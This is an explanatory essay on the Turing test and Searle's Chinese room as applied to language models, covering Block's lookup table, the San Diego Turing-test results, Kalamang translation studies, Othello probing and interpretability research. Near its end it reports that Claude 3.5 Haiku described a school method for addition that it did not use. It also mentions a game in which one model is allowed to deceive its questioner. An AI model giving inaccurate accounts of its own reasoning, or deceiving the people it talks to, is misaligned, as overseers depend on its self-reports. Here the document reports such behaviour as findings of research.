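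A conversation of eight messages, the typical length in San Diego's five-minute games, could go 10¹²⁰ different ways. The programmers could save space by storing just one reply to each sequence of messages the judge might type. The judge types four of the eight messages, so they would need about (10¹⁵)⁴, or 10⁶⁰, replies. Storing each reply in a single atom would take as many atoms as there are in hundreds of Suns.

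Nobody could build Block's machine, but his argument only needs it to be logically possible because, like the stopped clock, it is a counterexample to a definition.

Copeland replies that Turing needed to claim only that whatever passes the test in the real world thinks. A landlord can reasonably assume that anyone with a working key is a tenant, even though a burglar could in theory make the same key by filing metal at random. Block's table is far less likely than that burglar's key. It is a good objection to reading the test as a definition of thinking, but it hardly affects reading the test as evidence of thinking.

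Block also suggested that a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might pass the Turing test, since a machine only has to do as well as people, who get bored and misread questions. That would be a serious problem for the view that passing is evidence of thinking. But programs of this kind competed for the Loebner Prize for decades without ever convincing half the judges.

### Why a language model is not a table

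The largest version of LLaMa-3.1 has 405 billion parameters. Even if a judge could choose from only a million messages at each turn, far fewer than in reality, a table with a reply for every possible four-turn conversation would need 10²⁴ replies, or more than two trillion per parameter. The model therefore can't have a stored reply for each conversation, and has to work out most of its replies as it goes. The San Diego prompts also included news from after the models' training, so judges could ask the models about events that their training text didn't cover.

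Block's table is no reason to think that language models lack intelligence. He objected that every clever reply in the table was somebody else's work. He accepted that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, even if people had built those abilities into it. Language models do learn, although they learn from human writing and probably borrow some of their cleverest lines from it.

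Block described another machine that is a little more like a language model. It calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. He thought this machine would not be intelligent either, because when it appears to do philosophy it is only calculating the paths of particles. People often complain, similarly, that language models are only predicting the next word.

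This example is much less convincing than the table, and Block himself says it needs more discussion. The table does almost no calculation between question and answer, whereas the simulation has a counterpart for everything that happens in your brain, so a functionalist could well say that the simulation thinks. A language model doesn't simulate anybody's brain, but it does a lot of calculation that nobody wrote by hand. The phrase "predicting the next word" describes the goal of that calculation, not how the model achieves it.

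In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes psychologism. He argues that Block's lookup table fails to count as intelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, a sufficiently good examination of what a machine says might be enough to tell whether it thinks, whereas on Block's view someone would also have to examine how the machine produces its answers.

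### What the persona prompt changed

GPT-4.5 passed the test with the persona prompt and failed without it. If thinking meant passing the test, an instruction to be introverted and use slang would have turned an unthinking machine into a thinking one. That is hard to believe, so the result is a problem for treating the test as a definition of thinking, and it comes from a real machine rather than a hypothetical one like Block's table.

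(The failure without the persona is clear only among students. Among online participants, the model's win rate was not significantly below 50%.)

Someone could reply that GPT-4.5 already had the ability to pass and the prompt only brought it out. Block similarly distinguishes what a system is disposed to do from what it can do. For example, a clever person pretending to be stupid can still give intelligent answers, even though they aren't disposed to.

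This explanation is plausible. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, and a short description of a character can't teach a model to hold a conversation. The model also mattered, since LLaMa-3.1 did less well with the same persona. But the prompt brought out GPT-4.5's ability to sound like a certain kind of person, and probably didn't make it better at reasoning. The model presumably did about as much thinking, if it does any, in both conditions. Its win rate still doubled, which suggests that the win rate mostly measures something other than thinking.

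Jones and Bergen also found that, without the persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA among students or online participants. This doesn't show that the three are about equally intelligent, since ELIZA can be written in about two hundred lines of code and understands nothing. Judges could recognise GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 because they sounded like AI assistants, and some judged ELIZA to be human because it didn't.

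Jones and Bergen suggest the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. More precisely, they think it measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. An actor in a white coat may look more like a doctor than a real doctor in jeans does. It also means what it takes to pass will change as people's ideas about AI change, so a persona that worked in 2025 may seem suspicious a few years later.

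The judges' behaviour supports this interpretation. They relied much more on style than on reasoning, and they were accurate when they took ignorance as a sign of a human, which is an odd thing for a test of intelligence to reward.

GPT-4.5 needed more than superficial tricks to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen point out that the machine has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with. The judges could ask whatever they liked, and a convincing manner doesn't help much with a question that requires knowledge. GPT-4.5 had to understand their questions well enough to answer sensibly and remember what it had already said.

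The two interpretations are compatible because the model could converse without the persona, and the persona made it look human. A machine may fail the test for its style alone, so failing is very little evidence about whether it thinks. Passing is stronger evidence, but weaker than Turing had in mind, because he imagined an examiner who kept asking the machine to defend its choice of words, and most of the San Diego judges made small talk.

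### How researchers responded

Some critics had rejected the test before any model passed the three-party version. In 2023 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Iwan Williams argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that it is not a good benchmark for thought in language models. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* made the familiar objection that imitation and intelligence are different. Neither objection depended on machines failing the test, so GPT-4.5's success gave these critics no particular reason to change their minds.

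Others say that the test has lost its value because of language models. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) write that models now routinely pass in casual settings, but that few researchers count this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. They say this is because fluent text was a useful sign of a mind when it was scarce, and now it is everywhere.

In terms of Bayes' rule, people who now treat passing the test as weaker evidence of thinking are raising their estimate of how often an unthinking machine would pass. But fluent text from machines supports a higher estimate only if those machines don't think, which is the question at issue. If language models do think, fluent text has become common because thinking machines have become common. To avoid this circular reasoning, we need other evidence about what the models are doing.

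Candussio and colleagues would rather test whether people can tell when a machine is lying. In their game, a player questions two language models, one of which is allowed to deceive. Players in an Italian trial identified the deceptive model in 56.6% of games, while a simple rule based on signs such as short, hedged and unhelpful answers was right 75.6% of the time. As in the Turing test, people missed clues in the text.

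A third group treats a pass as one piece of evidence among many. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in *Nature*, answers yes. An extract on Briefly cites GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, followed by gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and work with mathematicians on proving theorems.

They sort the evidence into three levels, according to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels.

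This seems a sensible way to use the test. The San Diego judges rarely checked reasoning, and an olympiad tests little else, so each covers some of what the other misses. One objection is that people and language models aren't comparable in this way, because we credit people with intelligence without fully knowing how their minds work, whereas engineers know they trained language models to predict text. But knowing how engineers trained a model is not the same as knowing what it learned. A more basic disagreement is whether any amount of ability is enough for thinking, and someone who agrees with Searle about the Chinese room will say it isn't.

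Some people say that Turing never meant anyone to run the test. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him giggling as he read parts of the paper aloud, and called it "propaganda" for taking machine intelligence seriously. Turing also wrote that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones available in 1950. But he described how experimenters could collect statistics on the judges' answers, predicted how often judges would be right, and in 1952 called the game a test. He probably didn't need anyone to run it to make his point, but he had clearly thought about what would happen if they did. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) defends the more general idea of replacing a vague question about thought with a testable one.

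The clearest change is in views of the test itself. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures". He and Jones reinterpreted the test rather than concluding that GPT-4.5 thinks. Chen and colleagues come closest to that conclusion, but they rely on much more than a win rate.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction has turned out less well than the one about five-minute games. People now say that a chatbot is thinking while they wait for its answer, but the claim that it literally thinks is still disputed.

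## The Chinese room: the argument, and the room built and timed

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that a computer could win Turing's game and still understand nothing. His thought experiment assumes a program whose answers nobody can tell from a person's.

### The man and the rulebook

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) replied to claims about real software. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Schank's kind of program could work out that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out, because the programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not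 object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and for passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories, while he understands the English ones.

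A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so far as the program goes. Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either, at least not just by running the program. In 1984 he put the wider argument in three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, which means that they deal with symbols only by their form.
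2. Minds have semantic content, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.

It follows that running a program is not enough to make a mind. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he thought a computer's understanding was zero.

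The room is meant to support the third premise. Hardly anyone disputes the second, but the first is open to question. A program printed on paper is only syntax, whereas a computer running it is a physical machine in which some events cause others. David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle partly answers this in his paper by arguing that whatever a computer's materials contribute is irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on materials that don't contribute it. His answer works if understanding depends on materials, as crumbliness depends on butter. But a functionalist thinks understanding depends on the pattern of causes, which every machine running the program has in common.

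### Three replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the boxes of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that is merely a part of him does either.

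That last step is weak. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. So a part of a person can do something that the person can't.

David Cole adds that one program might answer some questions in Chinese and others in Korean, giving different memories and opinions in each language and denying in each that it knows the other. Neither set of memories and opinions would be the man's. If the program created any minds, they would be distinct from his, so his honest report that he understood nothing wouldn't show that they understood nothing. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

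Copeland and Cole have found a gap in Searle's answer, but they haven't shown that anything in the room understands. Searle complained that the only reason anyone gives for thinking something there understands is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to hamburgers. Searle said this concedes his main point, that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined the man inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know any of this. Jerry Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that Searle had not ruled out other links that might work.

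The brain-simulator reply supposes that the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle replaced the brain with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to the rulebook, and each connection between pipes stands for a connection between nerve cells. Searle found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He said the simulation copies the order of the firings but not the brain's power to cause thought. He left open whether something other than a brain could have that power, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll.

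The water-pipe version relies much more on the reader's intuition than the original room did. In the original, the man could at least testify that he didn't understand the symbols, but his testimony hardly matters when he is only operating pipes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a variation that is more awkward for Searle. A patient called Otto loses his nerve cells one at a time to a disease, and surgeons replace each with an artificial cell that Searle controls by radio from the room. If each new cell does exactly what the old one did, Otto goes on talking as before. Searle would have to say that Otto stops understanding at some point without ever mentioning it, which is possible but hard to believe. Zenon Pylyshyn described such a patient in 1980 as someone who keeps speaking normally but eventually stops meaning anything by it.

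### When the rulebook is a language model

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the argument as useless, on the grounds that a program able to converse in Chinese was science fiction. Anyone can now download a program that converses fluently in Chinese, and the man in the room could in principle carry out its steps by hand.

His rulebook would contain a short set of instructions for arithmetic and an enormous table of learned numbers, the model's parameters, whereas the rules Searle described match one shape with another. The man finds each Chinese token in a list and copies out the row of numbers beside it. He multiplies those numbers by others from the table, adds up the results, and uses the totals as the input to the next layer. After the last layer he has a score for every token in the vocabulary. He turns the scores into probabilities, rolls dice to choose a token, writes it on his slip,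 and repeats the process for the next token. He sees Chinese only when he looks up tokens and when he writes one down, and he works with numbers in between.

Another difference is where the rules come from. Schank's programmers understood restaurants and wrote down what they knew. Searle could say that any meaning in the program's answers was in the minds of the people who wrote or used the program. The numbers in a language model came from training, and most of the people who wrote the training text had no idea they were contributing to a program.

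Searle's argument applies to language models despite both differences. He let his opponents choose any formal program, and arithmetic is as formal as matching shapes. Some critics, including Paul and Patricia Churchland, thought networks were special. The Churchlands agreed with Searle about the original room but thought the problem was its kind of program, because they believed the brain transforms vectors rather than applying rules to symbols. But the man in the room can transform vectors too, and doing so would not help him understand Chinese.

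In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle. Searle had suggested that the brain may recognise a face without computing anything, and he regarded such abilities as biological. Networks running on ordinary digital computers now recognise faces very well. This is a fair objection to what Searle said about faces, but it doesn't extend to understanding, because he had already granted that a program could give perfect answers in Chinese.

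Marginal Revolution's *The Chinese Room Thinks*, a 2022 blog post, has the same problem. It claims that the impressive output of a Google language model "decisively answered" Searle, but his argument already assumes the best possible output, so better output can't refute it. The post also argues, more modestly, that Searle's conclusion was easier to accept when computers wrote stiff and limited prose. That is probably true, and it may explain why some people have changed their minds, but it doesn't challenge the argument's premises.

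### How long the man would take

We can estimate how long the man would need. A language model uses each parameter about once for every token, in one multiplication and one addition, so

seconds per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters ÷ operations per second

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and needs 248 million operations per token, two for each parameter. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a man who did one operation a second, without sleeping or making a mistake, would need about eight years for each token. For the 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-3.1, one of the models in the San Diego Turing tests, he would need about 26,000 years per token.

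This is generous, since few people can multiply two long decimals in a second. A 20-token reply from the larger model would take him more than half a million years, longer than our species has existed, not counting the time he would need to process the question. Searle's answer to the systems reply also requires the man to memorise all the model's numbers. At 500 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, they would fill about 500 volumes for GPT-2 small and about 1.6 million for the larger model.

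He could get help. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the whole population of China imitating a brain's nerve cells by telephone. If the work divides evenly and passing on a result takes no time, these crowds would need the following times for one token.

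| Workers | GPT-2 small | LLaMa-3.1 (405 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One man | 8 years | 26,000 years |
| 1,400 students | 2 days | 18 years |
| 1.4 billion people | under a second | 10 minutes |

Philosophers were arguing about speed long before anyone could quantify it. Daniel Dennett thought speed mattered a great deal, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to react isn't intelligent in any practical sense.

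The Churchlands compared Searle's argument to that of someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Steven Pinker thinks Searle made the same mistake by slowing a computation down until nobody would recognise it as understanding.

Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett and held that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, this would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

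Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. An engineer could pause a computer running a language model mid-sentence for a year, and the model would then finish the sentence exactly as it would have without the pause. If the uninterrupted run involved understanding, it is hard to see why the pause would remove it.

But this helps Searle less than it might seem to. If speed is irrelevant, the seeming absurdity of anything understanding Chinese while a man spends 26,000 years on one token is no evidence against understanding. The numbers make Pinker's warning more persuasive, because nobody has reliable intuitions about a calculation that outlasts civilisations and fills a national library. The man obviously doesn't know Chinese, whatever his speed, but we can't find out by picturing the whole process whether it amounts to understanding.

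### Rooms that people have built

Two hobby projects come close to a physical Chinese room, although neither speaks Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet* describes how Ishan Anand put GPT-2 small into an Excel file. The spreadsheet holds all 124 million parameters and does the arithmetic that the man in the room would do. It can continue a piece of text but can't chat, because this version of GPT-2 wasn't trained on conversation. According to The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet*, it handles at most ten tokens at a time. Anand built it for teaching, and anyone who can read a spreadsheet can follow the calculation step by step, much as Searle followed his rules.

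The other project is CraftGPT, which a developer known as sammyuri built inside the video game Minecraft out of redstone, a material that players use like electrical wiring. According to 80 Level's *This Minecraft Player Built Functional ChatGPT-Style AI Model Inside the Game*, it has 5,087,280 parameters in six layers, a vocabulary of 1,920 tokens, and room for 64 tokens of conversation, and the machine is 1,020 blocks long, 260 high and 1,656 wide, a volume of about 439 million blocks. It can hold a short conversation in simple English, but sammyuri warns in *CraftGPT* that it often wanders off topic or produces garbage, and that the demonstration video shows it at its best.

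CraftGPT takes about two hours to reply when special software runs the game at about 40,000 times its normal speed, according to sammyuri in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2025). At normal speed, a reply would take about nine years. A man with a pencil would need 118 days per token for a model of this size, by the formula above, so he could write about 28 tokens in nine years. CraftGPT at normal speed is therefore probably about as slow as Searle's man would be.

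These machines show that a language model is a list of steps that anyone could follow without knowing what the words mean. They don't test Searle's argument, because both sides expect the same result. If a volunteer worked through CraftGPT's arithmetic by hand, with a vocabulary in a language she didn't know, she would say that she hadn't understood the conversation. Searle would expect that, and so would supporters of the systems reply, who never claimed that the man in the room understands. They disagree about whether anything else understands, and timing the machine or counting its blocks can't settle that. A few critics, such as Larry Hauser, have suggested that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it, but the volunteer's report wouldn't settle that either.

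### A language model with a grammar book

Other researchers have, in effect, put the language model in the man's place. They give it an English book about a language that hardly appears in its training data, and ask it to translate. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues began this work with a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The test uses Kalamang, a Papuan language with virtually no presence on the web, and the main source is a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the other materials are a word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English.

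The match with Searle's room is loose. His rulebook doesn't give the meanings of the Chinese symbols, whereas a grammar book translates its examples into English. The model is more like a student with a textbook, and it can learn what the Kalamang words mean only if it understands the English ones.

Tanzer and colleagues suggested that a language model could learn to translate from the grammar book, but they had not separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could process the whole book at once, and scored its translations of 100 sentences. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a translation shares more short strings of letters and words with a correct one.

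| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the book's examples, although they make up less than a fifth of the text. For translation into English, adding the explanations made no real difference. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more neatly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence. They could also predict the scores fairly well from how many of the words in the test appeared somewhere in the prompt. The explanations probably helped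 mainly because they mention some Kalamang words, and a plain word list was more useful than the explanations.

The model could make some use of grammar. In another test, it had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and one with its words in the wrong order. It did best when given the examples plus a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its usual word order. Adding the list raised its accuracy by up to three percentage points over the examples alone.

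Later results on translation mostly agree. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) also found that example sentences helped more than a full grammar, and that a model given those sentences did about as well as a human linguist.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on other languages and their reference materials, rewarding it for good translations, and then tested it on Kalamang. They used a similar score that gives no credit for matching whole words. The model scored 34.6 translating into Kalamang with a dictionary, example sentences and passages of grammar. In separate runs, the score fell to 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the examples and 26.3 without the dictionary. It was 17.0 without any of the three.

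One test sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the materials, the model produced "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." Without them, it produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is good English but almost unrelated to the original.

This was not a very fair test of grammar, because each prompt contained only two passages from a grammar book, which software chose by matching strings of text. The passages may often have been about the wrong rule. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites earlier work in which finding the right rule was a bottleneck and models also struggled to apply complicated rules once they had them.

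*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) comes closer to Searle's rulebook. The researchers invented pairs of artificial languages and gave models the complete formal rules for translating sentences from one into the other. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar grew and the sentences got longer. The models used the wrong words, made up new ones, or left words untranslated. Unlike Searle's man, who follows his rules perfectly and understands nothing, these models follow explicit rules rather badly, though they converse fluently in languages for which nobody gave them rules.

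The Kalamang results don't clearly support Searle. A model that ignores explanations and copies examples isn't necessarily just matching patterns, since children learn their first language almost entirely from examples, and nobody concludes that they don't understand it. Aycock and colleagues cautiously suggest that people differ from language models in how they use explanations, because people tend to learn to solve problems more efficiently when someone explains the worked examples. The best current models may well get more out of a grammar book than the ones tested, since Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and the model that Šnajdr and colleagues trained for Kalamang had only four billion parameters.

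A better score wouldn't settle the argument, because Searle already assumed that the man in the room would answer perfectly. Evidence against his third premise would have to come from something other than the answers, which is one reason researchers have started studying what the numbers inside a model represent.

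## The Chinese room: what is found inside the symbol manipulation

Some critics of language models argue that a system that learns only from the form of language will have nothing in it that corresponds to the world, and that its answers will eventually show this. A machine's answers could refute this argument, though not Searle's, and researchers can also look inside the network for anything that corresponds to the world.

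### The octopus on the cable

The claim's best-known defence is a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A says. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

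The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it may have noticed that these words appear in the same sort of message as "mango" and "nail", so it sends what B used to send in reply to such messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she assumes the writer meant something by it. Later a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail at this task because it requires connecting words with real things.

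Their argument rests on defining meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person can use *e* to communicate. To understand is to get from *e* to *i*. Text supplies only the expressions, so they conclude that nobody could learn the pairing from text alone. They add that more text wouldn't help, however long the octopus listens.

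Bender and Koller agree with Searle that manipulating symbols is not understanding, but they also expect the imitation to fail. People keep saying new things about a changing world, and the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which doesn't know what words mean, would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Because they predict this failure, their view is easier to test than Searle's.

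### What GPT-2 answered, and what later models do

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear attack. In their prompt, Robinson cries that a bear is chasing him and he has only sticks, and a survivalist starts to advise him. In one continuation, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear and run faster to the store, and in another, to strap the sticks to his chest. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, he told Robinson to hug the bear and die. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words appear with "bear" and "sticks" but not what the words mean.

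They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any model that learns only from text.

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic had already failed when their paper came out in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text. After seeing some worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 can't simply have memorized the answers. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points to much smaller networks that have also learned to add. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked how far a learner can get by preferring simple theories.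 A rule for adding is much simpler than a list of sums, and it also works for sums that aren't on the list.

Current chatbots can handle the bear attack too. They usually ask or guess what kind of bear it is, which matters because standard North American advice is to fight back against a black bear but play dead when a brown bear attacks in self-defence. They can also suggest improvements to a coconut catapult.

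These successes are less damaging to Bender and Koller's argument than the sums, because language models have read bear-safety leaflets and the octopus has read only two people's messages. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, agree that the octopus would fail, but ask what would happen if it had also spent 20 years tapped into the transatlantic internet cable. Bender and Koller can't easily object to the extra reading, since they said that the amount of text makes no difference. They could object that modern chatbots learn from more than text, since engineers reward them for replies that people like and most leading models also take images. Bender and Koller explicitly exempted systems with extra information of this kind. That is a reasonable defence against the chatbots, but it doesn't apply to GPT-3, which did its arithmetic after training on text alone.

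They could also fall back on Searle's position that even perfect answers would not amount to understanding. But that would not settle whether anything inside the network corresponds to the world.

### Reading the activity and changing it

To look for such a correspondence, researchers often start with a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off the network's activity. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the vector **x** at some layer each time, and labels each vector with the correct value of the property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible value *k*,

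score(*k*) = **w***ₖ* · **x** + *bₖ*

and picks the value with the highest score. Training sets the numbers **w** and *b*, and the researcher then tries the probe on inputs it hasn't seen.

A complicated probe might do well only because the probe itself computes the property from partial information about the input. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random parameters, where its accuracy can't come from anything the network learned.

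A probe can't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also alter the activity to see whether the output changes accordingly. A thermometer may show the temperature as accurately as the thermostat beside it, but only the thermostat will turn the heating off if you warm it with your hand.

### The network that learned Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in *Emergent World Representations*, which first appeared in 2022. They trained a small network of the same general type as GPT-2 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc turns over any line of enemy discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so its legality depends on the current colours of the discs on the board, which may have changed several times.

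Each of the 60 squares where a player can move was a token, and the network learned to predict the next token in a game's list of moves. It received no rules and no picture of a board. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers then measured how often each version's top prediction was an illegal move, and how often the best probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty.

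| Network | Illegal moves | Probe's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93% | about 25% |
| Championship games | 5% | about 9% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The network had not memorised its games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%.

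Next they adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched an altered board, for example one with a black disc turned white. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on that board. The two lists differed by about 2.6 moves on average before the change and by about 0.1 afterwards. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

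That is strong evidence that the network represented the board internally and used that representation to choose moves. Its training data contained no boards, so the result contradicts the claim that a system trained on form learns only patterns of form.

Researchers have since argued about how closely the representation resembles a board. Early doubts concerned the probe. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, and Li and colleagues got their good results with a more complicated kind, which might have computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda resolved this in 2023 by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A linear probe then read almost the whole board correctly. The network predicts moves for both players, so it makes sense that it represents discs as "mine" or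 "yours".

A later objection is harder to answer. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two collaborators examined individual neurons and found many local rules but no general procedure for turning discs over. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular square and two neighbouring squares are full. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network treats two games alike when they lead to the same board. The network trained on random games mostly did, but the one trained on championship games did not, although it usually predicted legal moves. In 2025 they trained such networks to report the board, and the reported boards were often wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The networks seemed to rely on whatever part of the position was enough to predict the next move.

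The intervention result still stands despite these findings, because a collection of local rules can keep track of a board, and in the random-games network it evidently did so very accurately. But the findings make it misleading to say that the network worked out the rules of Othello, as a person might after watching a few games.

### What researchers have found in language models

The world of Othello is small, and a list of moves fully determines the state of the board. Ordinary text leaves out most of the world and contains errors, so the Othello result doesn't automatically apply to language models.

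Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama 2, a text-only model, represents where places are. They gave it the names of about 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from its activations. In the largest version of the model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in position. Llama 2's training text described countries, borders and journeys, and the positions of places summarize much of that information well. The experiment mainly tested whether the information was there, and it provides little evidence about when the model uses it.

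The best evidence that models use their internal representations is from 2025. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but they found activity that represented it, and this activity helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would not have responded this way.

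They also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, it already had activity for words that might end that line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So a model that produces one word at a time can still prepare for a word several places ahead.

Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a July 2026 survey by Keller and Eisenmann, gives a similar picture. Researchers have found artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts and circuits that carry out multi-step reasoning, but they are still far from explaining everything that language models do.

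### Patchworks of shortcuts

Researchers have also found many improvised methods inside language models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of pathways estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that several other language models also do arithmetic with what they called a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic covers some kinds of sum, and the model combines many of them to produce an answer.

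So a model trained on text can learn to add, contrary to what Bender and Koller claimed, though it doesn't learn the method taught in school. The patchwork it learns is more than a list of memorised sums, since it gives correct answers to new ones.

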